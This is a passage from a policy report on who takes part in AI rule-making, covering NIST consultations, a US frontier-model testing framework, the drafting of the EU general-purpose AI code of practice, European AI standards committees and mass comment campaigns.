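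The Institute names around 40 of the commenters, and roughly 35 of them are companies or trade associations. The rest are mostly universities, think tanks and groups such as the Partnership on AI. None is a trade union or a consumer organisation. The Institute picked filings it found noteworthy, not a random sample, but the list suggests who has the staff to answer such questions.

The consultation also gained from industry responses. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an AI agent that causes harm while doing something it had permission to do. Few outsiders would have noticed this problem, which could determine whether anyone has to report such an event. The app developers' association ACT asked NIST not to assume that every company has the computing resources of the largest companies, because that would shut out small developers.

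Other advice suited the interests of those who gave it. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted agents to have them. Almost everyone asked NIST to extend its existing guidance rather than build a new system, and the trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned against "premature, overly prescriptive" requirements.

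In NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that established security principles need adapting to them. But if most of the detailed comments came from companies that build, use or protect agents, NIST can learn little from this agreement about whether anyone else would accept the same level of risk.

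Groups that worry about the most serious dangers of AI do reply to technical consultations. When NIST sought comments in 2024 on a plan for taking part in international AI standards, it heard from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and the campaign group ControlAI, as well as from trade bodies such as the Business Roundtable and the Consumer Technology Association. In the Action Plan submissions, IFP found 605 recommendations (13% of the total) about gathering evidence of AI's risks and 721 (15%) about security, with some counted in both groups. Among companies, Carvão and colleagues single out Anthropic, which wrote that developers like itself should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.

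The organisations discussed safety testing at some length, but individuals wrote very little about it because nearly all of them were writing about copyright.

The timing of a consultation may make this worse. According to research on EU agencies cited by Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, early consultations attract more experts and non-business groups, while regulated industries dominate the late ones about implementation. A broad early question about what AI policy should achieve can draw thousands of people. By the time the government asks how many days a developer should have to report a failed test, most of them have stopped taking part, but the companies that will have to file the report are still responding.

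### A testing framework without a consultation

The US government sometimes makes AI policy without consulting the public. For example, it did not seek public comment on the voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for, under which the government tests the most powerful AI models before their release. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they first release them to trusted partners.

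According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy non-profit, the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, sets the standards for what counts as one and makes the final decision about each model. FAS objects that no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch the agency's mistakes.

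None of this obviously breaks notice-and-comment rules, because the framework is voluntary and began with a presidential order. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from them.

There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Publishing a test for whether a model can break into computer networks would show hostile governments what the United States can detect, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Officials may also have thought a months-long consultation would be too slow when new models appear so often.

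These reasons apply much more to the contents of the tests than to the procedure. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can appeal. NIST had asked the public about the security of AI agents a few months earlier, and companies answered in detail.

The developers in the framework deal with the officials who test their models, so they can presumably complain to them. A hospital that depends on one of those models has no such contact, nor does a university researcher who could judge the tests, and neither can write a useful objection to a definition that isn't public.

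## Who had a say in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU also has rules for the most powerful AI models, and it invited outsiders to help work out the details. About a thousand people took part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025. The drafting process was much easier to join than JTC 21, but the companies that build the models could talk to the drafters in ways that most other participants could not.

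The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models pose a "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

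The code sets out how to do all this in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few providers of systemic-risk models need the safety chapter, which is the closest thing the EU has to a safety standard for those models. The Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author keeps up to date. The Commission directs companies to the code instead.

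### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, called for participants on 30 July 2024. Companies, civil society groups, rightsholders' organisations, academics and other independent experts had until 25 August to fill in a form, according to the Commission. This gave them less than four weeks, during the summer holidays, but applicants did not need an appointment from a national standards body.

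Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office wrote the code of practice. They chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how companies should govern them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period, describes the routine for each draft. The chairs discussed the draft with the working groups online, accepted written comments for about two weeks, met the model providers separately and reported back to a plenary of all participants. They also briefed the member states.

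The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second followed five weeks later, on 19 December. In their opening statement to the Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs acknowledged that they had had little time and had mainly clarified the text and added essential details. Participants had until 15 January to comment, a period that included Christmas and New Year. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July.

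Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary. In a closing message, which appears in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 "stakeholders" and counted 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. These people came from far fewer organisations, nearly 400 by one count. In the earlier formula, the AI Office had made the effort of taking part (*C*) very low, but this did not necessarily give participants a good chance of changing the text (*p*).

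### Different ways to reach the chairs

Model providers attended the same meetings as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission acknowledged that the draft drew on this workshop and on a written consultation. The consultation was open to everybody and received almost 430 submissions, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). So anyone could write to the chairs before drafting began, but providers could also answer the chairs' questions and argue with them.

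Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that counted JTC 21's members on LinkedIn, investigated the process with the German campaign group LobbyControl. Their April 2025 report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on companies' lobby papers and interviews with insiders. They found that 15 American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of a reported list of workshop invitees, which implies a little over 30 names in total. The list also included some European names, such as the French developer Mistral.

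The other 350 or so organisations could take part only through the working groups and plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, Slido, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Some were given speaking slots, but the deadline to apply could fall before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about. Because a popular vote favours worries that many groups share, a narrow objection to one clause, which is often the most useful kind, would rarely reach the top ten.

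Participants also had difficulty finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards.

Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, recalled that the organisers told the groups only minor changes were still possible. By then, the model providers had been meeting the chairs for about five months.

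The European Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet (2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) that everybody had an equal chance to take part and used "the same channels". But the Commission's web page says that the providers had workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation", which is hard to reconcile with his statement.

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) offers a better defence: the code is mainly addressed to these companies. They would have to carry out its measures, and they had information about their models that the chairs needed. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. These are good reasons to hold workshops for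 providers, but they don't explain why civil society had to wait until the spring for a workshop of its own.

The workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised all participants a high-level record, which could have narrowed the gap, and the European Commission repeated the promise in December. The following April, Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they had not received the minutes. If so, a rights group would not have known the companies' arguments, so it could not respond to them.

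The chairs do not appear to have replied to the investigation. A few weeks earlier, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and wanted to share their thinking early.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations. But the chairs decided on the text and did not count votes, so being able to talk to them mattered more than how many organisations each side had.

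Most participants depended on written comments to influence the code, and outside consultants may have read these before the chairs did. Insiders said that a consortium working for the AI Office reviewed or summarised the comments. The consortium consisted of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone was a business partner of Microsoft, Intellera belonged to a company that works closely with several model providers, and the think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

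The two campaign groups raised these ties with the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups had consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. The investigation contains no example of a consultant distorting a comment.

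Much of the investigation relies on accounts from participants who were unhappy with the process, some of them anonymous. But the Commission's own web pages describe the separate workshops, which were the most important difference in access.

### Three provisions, draft by draft

Google's demands are unusually easy to trace because Germany has a public register of lobbying. Google Germany's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists six papers on the code, totalling 130 pages. Google sent them to German ministries and members of parliament, not to the chairs, but Germany, like every member state, has a seat on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished code. A charity with one policy officer would struggle to write anything like the longest paper, which has 102 pages and went to the economics ministry on the day that comments on the second draft closed.

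The second draft of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination in its list of risks that providers had to assess and reduce. A second list of risks was optional. In papers for member states, Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be moved to the optional list, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical words. The third draft made this change, so a provider had to look for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

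The companies appear to have got what they asked for, but their requests may not be the reason. The AI Act itself defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a hiring tool can discriminate without any advanced model inside it. Google had also argued, in the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, that the list should contain risks that can be reduced effectively in the model itself, which the chairs could have accepted whoever had argued it.

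In March 2025, some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern" that drafts of the code were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

The final code lists four risks that every provider using the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but providers must also search for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do.

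The second draft of the code required "due diligence" on the copyright status of data sets that a provider obtained from others. In a summary sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, Google asked for "reasonable efforts" instead. Three weeks later, the third draft called for providers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such data sets. Lawyers use the phrase so often that the match alone is weak evidence of Google's influence. However, the third draft also replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a call for reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output.

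The final chapter has no separate measure on other people's data sets, so the companies did even better on that point. It is stricter than the third draft on output, since providers must install technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

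*External evaluation.* Google also objected to compulsory risk assessments by third parties, which it said could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, its one-page version for members of the German parliament, it complained of outside assessments at every step of development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the most serious dangers of AI, wanted testing by qualified, independent third parties to be compulsory. It asked the EU for this in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), which is in the same German register.

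The final code gave both sides something. It requires independent evaluators, in addition to the provider's own staff, to test a systemic-risk model. A provider can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception sensibly addresses the worry about bottlenecks, but it could become a large loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

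The drafts and lobby papers show what changed and who wanted it, but not why the chairs agreed. Unlike a US agency using notice and comment, the chairs had no duty to answer significant objections. The third draft often matches Google's requests, but these documents don't establish how much of that is due to Google.

### The final months and the signatures

The chairs received the last written comments by the end of March, and the Commission published the code in July without another public draft in between. Lobbying continued, and in April the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who supported a strong code, wrote in an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. If they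 were right, most participants had the least access when the text became final.

The companies also had leverage because the code is voluntary and the Commission needed them to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. Charities could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders did leave. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them, though they worried that their presence made the process look legitimate.

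Meta did not sign the final version either. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full code as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list included no major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Companies that refuse to sign the code still have to obey the Act. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, while non-signatories must show that they comply with the Act in another way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the code affects non-signatories too, because it informs the Commission's judgement of their alternatives.

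Industry did not get everything it wanted. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed the code for being simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the Act, but still thought the testing duties were too vague and the paperwork too heavy.

### The code in use

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

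The Commission was still using the July 2025 text in September 2026, but people were already interpreting parts of it. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires providers to divide this work into four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The report adds a detailed checklist. Companies will probably treat the checklist as what the Commission expects, so such guidance can matter as much as a change to the code's wording.

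GovAI, a research organisation, found that the code also gives providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and report the results. Providers use different methods and baselines, which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, credit the code with extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, but warn that providers' discretion and industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

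Several non-profits that once feared the code would be too weak now defend it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully, with fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report, because the strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

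The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce where companies that signed the code can discuss how to apply it. Civil society groups sit on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act as a whole. In November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from a Portuguese AI company.

The drafting of the code had more participants than JTC 21 and was easier to join, but access was still unequal. Inviting another thousand people to the online meetings would have left the same thirty or so companies in the workshops. A civil society workshop in October 2024, before the chairs had written anything, would probably have done more to make access equal.

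## Who fills the empty seats on standards committees?

JTC 21 has no fixed number of seats, but job applicants, patients and small software firms hardly ever attend, even though its standards will affect them. The people who do attend decide what will suit those who don't. Some have a mandate from the people affected, while others represent a client or are funded by a grant.

### Consultants

Consultants made up 17% of the names that Corporate Europe Observatory found on LinkedIn. The formula *p* × *S* > *C* doesn't fit them well, because a consultant can profit from sitting on the committee without changing the standard. She learns how the text is developing months before competitors who wait for the public enquiry, and she can tell clients that she served on the committee. Her firm can count the hours as training and marketing.

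Other consultants attend because a client pays them to. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, and neither can most committee members, who learn only a speaker's name and country. Suppose a consultant argues that companies should be free to choose their own bias test. The other members will want to check her argument carefully if a software vendor is paying her, but if she works for a hospital that buys such software, the same argument suggests that buyers could accept the rule.

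Consultancies that lobby the EU institutions must name their clients in a public register, but the EU did not design the register to cover committees run by private bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory demanded a similar duty for standards work, but the European Commission did not respond separately to this demand in its reply to the Ombudsman. Consultancies could reasonably object to publishing a full client list, since most clients have nothing to do with any given standard. A rule that only required consultants to say who, if anyone, is paying them to attend would avoid this problem.

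Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as a branch of industry, which is also a little too simple because their interests can differ from those of other companies. A company that has to comply with a standard usually wants it to be short and cheap to follow, while a consultant who sells help with compliance has some reason to want a long one. The small firms that can't interpret the standard themselves will pay for that help.

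### Company experts who hold the pen

Company experts formally represent the national standards body that appointed them, though their employers pay them. Their influence depends a good deal on whether they serve as convenor, editor or project leader (the person who leads the work on one standard).

Experts comment on a draft clause by clause and normally propose new wording. The group works through the comments until no important participant keeps objecting, which is roughly what standards bodies mean by consensus. This favours the existing text, because it stays unless someone who wants a change persuades the group.

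The editor also turns loose agreements into sentences. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a group agrees that providers ought to consult the people a system affects, the editor still has to choose between the two words, and a representative who missed the meeting may not notice the choice for months.

This work takes a lot of time. In December 2025 the group writing the risk-management standard was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC's newsletter. If each request took five minutes, 400 would take about 33 hours of meetings. A trade union representative who can spare ten hours a month, the top of the range that Saint-Aubin estimated for one standard, would need over three months to sit through them. Whoever runs a project also has a large say in what gets set aside. To save time, this group had put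 off contributions towards a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up in 2026.

Not every editor from a company is a lobbyist, though. Few people volunteer to write standards, and the same newsletter appealed for more contributions to the draft on data sets. A company that lends an engineer for two years may give everyone else a text they couldn't have produced themselves.

Even the people who write a draft standard cannot be sure it will go through. The working group on the quality-management standard agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the national standards bodies stopped it three months later.

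### Trade associations

Trade associations, which are funded by membership fees, represent whole industries and usually stand in for companies too small to send anyone. But large members tend to pay the most and supply the experts who write the association's positions. When members disagree, for instance over whether a model's developer or the company using it should carry out a test, the association may have to stay silent on the clause that matters most to its small members.

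Companies also try to influence the rules for setting standards. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents national business federations, answered the EU's questions about revising its 2012 regulation on standard-setting. It wanted standards to be developed faster and more inclusively, but insisted on keeping decisions by consensus. It also proposed a quality check on every draft request that the Commission sends to the standards bodies, which would restrain the Commission more than the companies.

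Consensus protects anyone who can keep objecting, so large companies and charities both defend the principle. It helps a large company more, because the company can object in every meeting while a charity attends only a few.

### Representatives the public pays for

The EU pays the four Annex III organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. The grants below are yearly averages from the European Commission and cover all the organisations' standards work, including AI, toys and machinery.

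| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
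| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions |

The grants come to about €4.2 million a year, and the largest goes to SBS, which represents small businesses. Small firms need a representative, but their interests differ from the public's. A firm with ten employees, for example, may want lighter paperwork than a consumer group would accept. SBS also holds the most useful post of the four, because its convenor runs the group that wrote EN 18286. ETUC and ANEC lead a task group on who takes part, which doesn't write the technical requirements.

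If an expert costs €100,000 a year with travel and overheads, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to cover every subject on which CEN and CENELEC write standards. Galvagna thought AI alone would need more than one. When SC 42, the international committee, met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's inclusiveness newsletter could attend in person, so they worked from the meeting documents.

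The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU money mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and a shortage of skills. Some of their AI work depends on other donors. For example, the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund, supported an ANEC webinar that introduced a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights.

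None of the four can vote. A 2022 amendment to the regulation reserves decisions on standards requested by the Commission for the national standards bodies. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that the lawmakers had large companies in mind. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI, the third European standards body, than the organisations representing all the other stakeholders. The amendment removed the companies' votes on these decisions without giving any to consumers or workers.

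The Commission funds the Annex III organisations, consults them before it requests a standard, and cites their presence as evidence that the process is inclusive. An organisation in that position might hesitate to say that its presence achieves little, but ANEC and ETUC have been fairly blunt about how few of their suggestions are adopted. ETUC's members can also replace its leaders, so it comes closer than most stand-ins to being a delegate whom the absent people could dismiss.

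StandICT, another EU-funded programme, pays individual experts instead of organisations. Europeans who work on digital standards apply in open calls for fellowships, usually worth several thousand euros. The money covers travel and some working time, but not a salary. The programme suits university researchers whose departments don't value standards work, and freelancers who would otherwise lose pay for the days they spend on it.

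Fellows have the powers that come with their committee posts, and they can become editors like anyone else. But the grant doesn't make them represent any group. A fellow who works on bias, for example, doesn't have to report to the people biased systems harm. Some fellows are also consultants who might have attended anyway. StandICT does publish profiles of many fellows, so outsiders can learn more about who is paying them than about who is paying an ordinary consultant.

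### Non-profits, inside and outside the delegations

Several other non-profits take part without the regular grants that Annex III organisations receive, so they rely more on foundations, members or project money. Those at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 included Equinet, ForHumanity and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. The European Commission also counts Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, among the active participants.

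These groups bring knowledge that a committee of engineers is likely to lack. Equality bodies handle discrimination complaints, so Equinet can tell the committee what evidence a rejected applicant would need. 5Rights speaks for children, who couldn't join a national standards body even if they had the time, but they didn't choose 5Rights and can't replace it. ForHumanity and Algorithm Audit have a professional interest in auditing, and a standard that required more of it would probably benefit their field. These groups' arguments may still be right, but non-profits can have a stake in the text too.

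Representatives of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing the risks of AI, came to Copenhagen as part of their national delegations, ETUC reports. If they persuade a national committee, they can change how that country votes. A liaison such as Equinet can say what it likes under its own name but cannot vote.

In return, she has to present the national position in the meeting, including the parts she argued against. She also has to win over a national committee that industry may well dominate. A group with several experts could use both routes, with one person speaking freely and another working on the vote, but most groups have trouble sending even one expert.

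### Officials

Officials, who are paid by taxpayers, have the best formal claim to speak for everyone because they answer indirectly to elected politicians. Seven officials, all from the Commission's digital department, hold the title of "European Counsellor" in JTC 21. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act works in practice. The other two, who deal with cybersecurity and the coordination of digital standards, are less active. The Commission has also urged national authorities to send their own people.

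The counsellors who advise the experts have influence because they are officials in the same office that will judge the finished standard. For most harmonised standards, the Commission relies on outside consultants to check whether the text meets the law, but for AI it decided to do this itself. When a counsellor says that a clause looks too vague, the drafters know that the office may later reject the standard if they don't change it.

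By December 2025, for example, the Commission had reviewed the working draft of the committee's cybersecurity standard and identified changes needed before the standard could support the Act. The drafting team responded by comprehensively rewriting the draft. No charity or company in JTC 21 has comparable power over a text, even one that holds the editor's post.

Hennessy and Mügge place this in a wider theory of how governments steer private rule-makers. A government that has *delegated* authority can threaten to take it back. If it *enlists* a body that already has its own authority, it must rely on persuasion, money and endorsement. CEN and CENELEC are closer to delegation and ISO to enlistment, though the distinction is often unclear. The EU can set legal conditions for the European bodies, negotiate over the request, help to fund them and refuse to cite their standards. It has far fewer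 tools at the international level.

The researchers drew on more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews. Two people who write standards in JTC 21 told them that the experts had pushed back against international texts that did not fit the Act, and the researchers understand that Commission officials have commented on such mismatches too. They treat this cautiously because they could not check it against any record of the meetings. A Commission policymaker told them that knowledge, rather than political pressure, wins arguments in standard-setting. That is probably true of many technical points, but officials can win an argument more easily when the other side needs their approval.

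Officials are an imperfect substitute for the public. There are too few of them to follow every meeting of five working groups, and they are not allowed to interfere with technical content that complies with the law, even if the standard is weaker than patients or job applicants would like. The Commission also has its own interest in getting the standards finished.

### The fast track of October 2025

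By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule, and the Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which the national standards bodies sit, postponed any new JTC 21 project that wasn't directly linked to the Commission's request. At a meeting from 14 to 16 October, the boards also adopted two exceptional measures.

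CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced measures, which they called temporary, to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The first asked JTC 21 to have small groups of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments". The second allowed a standard to skip the Formal Vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN and CENELEC said that they had consulted the Annex III organisations and their institutional partners. They did not name the six drafts in their public statement, but *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, identified the subjects as trustworthiness, data sets and bias.

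Project leaders responsible for several of the AI standards objected within days. In a letter summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they asked for the return of the usual consensus process and argued that giving the drafts to "handpicked" experts broke the standards bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. They understood the deadline, but they also had an interest in keeping control of the texts, which doesn't make them wrong about the rules. According to Hennessy and Mügge, national bodies in Europe and the United States also raised concerns.

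The Commission backed the boards, and at the Copenhagen meeting its representatives blamed most of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, small groups make sense, because adding people doesn't help when only a few of them can write the clauses. A handful of experts can also produce a more coherent text than several dozen who negotiate each sentence. If about five people already do most of the writing, as one national committee officer estimated, the first measure partly made an existing arrangement official.

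But choosing from "already-active" experts favours people who had time to take part. Companies and consultancies are more likely to have such people than a charity whose only expert follows four standards at once. That expert would see the text when it was nearly finished, and the working group would have less time to hear her objections. ETUC reports that JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the decisions, but its newsletter gives no details of the changes.

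The second measure attracted less attention, but it may matter more to people outside the committee, who cannot comment until the enquiry. If a standard passes the enquiry and skips the Formal Vote, CEN and CENELEC will not deal with the comments until the next version. A patient group could therefore report a serious flaw and explain it well, and companies might still follow the flawed text for years. The group's best hope would be to persuade enough national bodies to vote against the draft, which is much harder than sending in a comment.

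Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented. They argue that if the Commission pressed for them, it went well beyond its role and came close to taking over the standards bodies' authority. Whether it did remains unconfirmed. Hennessy and Mügge finished their interviews seven months before the decision, and the Commission's public support for the measures in November doesn't prove that it had demanded them in October. They warn that such interference could damage trust in European standards, even if it brings the texts closer to the Act.

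The fast track saved less time in 2026 than its supporters had hoped. The quality-management standard was the furthest advanced, but its defeat in January meant it couldn't skip the Formal Vote. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the revised version, making it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

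The draft standard on bias, one of the fast-tracked subjects, reached public enquiry only in October 2026, a year after the boards had acted. Because the enquiry lasts twelve weeks, the standard has almost no chance of being published by the end of the year. The small groups may still have saved time, since nobody knows how long the full working groups would have taken.

Meanwhile, there was less reason to hurry. In July the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. CEN and CENELEC would have time to work through the comments on bias before companies have to comply. But if the national bodies approve the draft and the boards let it skip the Formal Vote, the two organizations will have to leave those comments for the second edition.

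## Do mass campaigns and AI-written comments make up for low participation?

When few people take part in a rulemaking, campaigners can ask more people to write in. American groups did this with postcards long before the internet, and AI now makes it cheaper. But a hundred thousand copies of one letter mainly add participants, not the points of view or expertise that a rulemaking may also lack.

### How a campaign works

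In a mass comment campaign, an organisation writes a short letter about a proposed rule and asks its supporters to send it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the letters through software similar to a plagiarism checker, then publishes one copy of each letter with the number received.

Brookings' *More than spam?* covers 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014. Mass campaigns targeted 57 of them, or 16%. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and theirs were more than twice as large on average. Industry was far more active in meetings and other direct lobbying of the EPA, so campaigns partly offset the imbalance in numbers.

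The letters tend to contain little detail. Only a quarter of the advocacy campaigns mentioned a specific part of the proposed rule, compared with 45% of industry campaigns. Many made general statements such as "I value clean air". Changing the rule may not be a campaign's main purpose, because the campaign also shows a group's members that it is working for them, which may encourage donations.

Comments are not votes in notice-and-comment rulemaking, so extra copies of the same letter carry no additional legal weight. There is also a practical reason to ignore the number of copies, because people who send form letters are not a random sample of the public and counting them would favor whoever has the longest mailing list.

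### What the EPA did with the letters

*Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by the political scientist Steven Balla and co-authors, examined more than 1,000 campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. One co-author, Prasad, reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* how the EPA treated 720 campaigns and 417 comments that companies and other organisations wrote on their own behalf.

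| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in the EPA's replies | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The researchers measured how closely the final rule matched each request by comparing the two on five points, including which companies and substances were covered and when the rule took effect. The EPA nearly always replied to campaigns but seldom made the requested changes. The average campaign letter was only 223 words long.

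These figures don't prove that the EPA dismissed the campaigns because they were campaigns. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for lighter duties or later deadlines. An agency may find it easier to move a deadline than to justify a stricter limit. In the Brookings sample, 57% of campaigns asked the EPA to adopt its proposal unchanged, and their success is hard to measure by counting requested changes.

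Large numbers of comments can also affect what an agency discusses. The political scientist Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice to a rule when commenters raised the subject or when many comments arrived. Adding a discussion is easier for an agency than adding a requirement, but it gives campaigners something to cite later. Politicians use the numbers too. In 2011 an EPA official told a House committee that more than 800,000 comments supported a clean air rule. About two-thirds of those comments came from campaigns.

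So far, AI rules have attracted few form letters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) searched US federal notices about AI and set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. It identified 2,024 of these as form letters, about a fifth as many as in an average EPA campaign. The true figure may be higher, because some of the other short comments could be copies and NITRD removed duplicates from the replies on the AI Action Plan.

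A campaign would probably achieve even less in a European public enquiry, where a thousand identical letters might become a single row in a table of comments. A well-written comment from the sponsor's staff could still be worth sending, but it wouldn't need the thousand signatures.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

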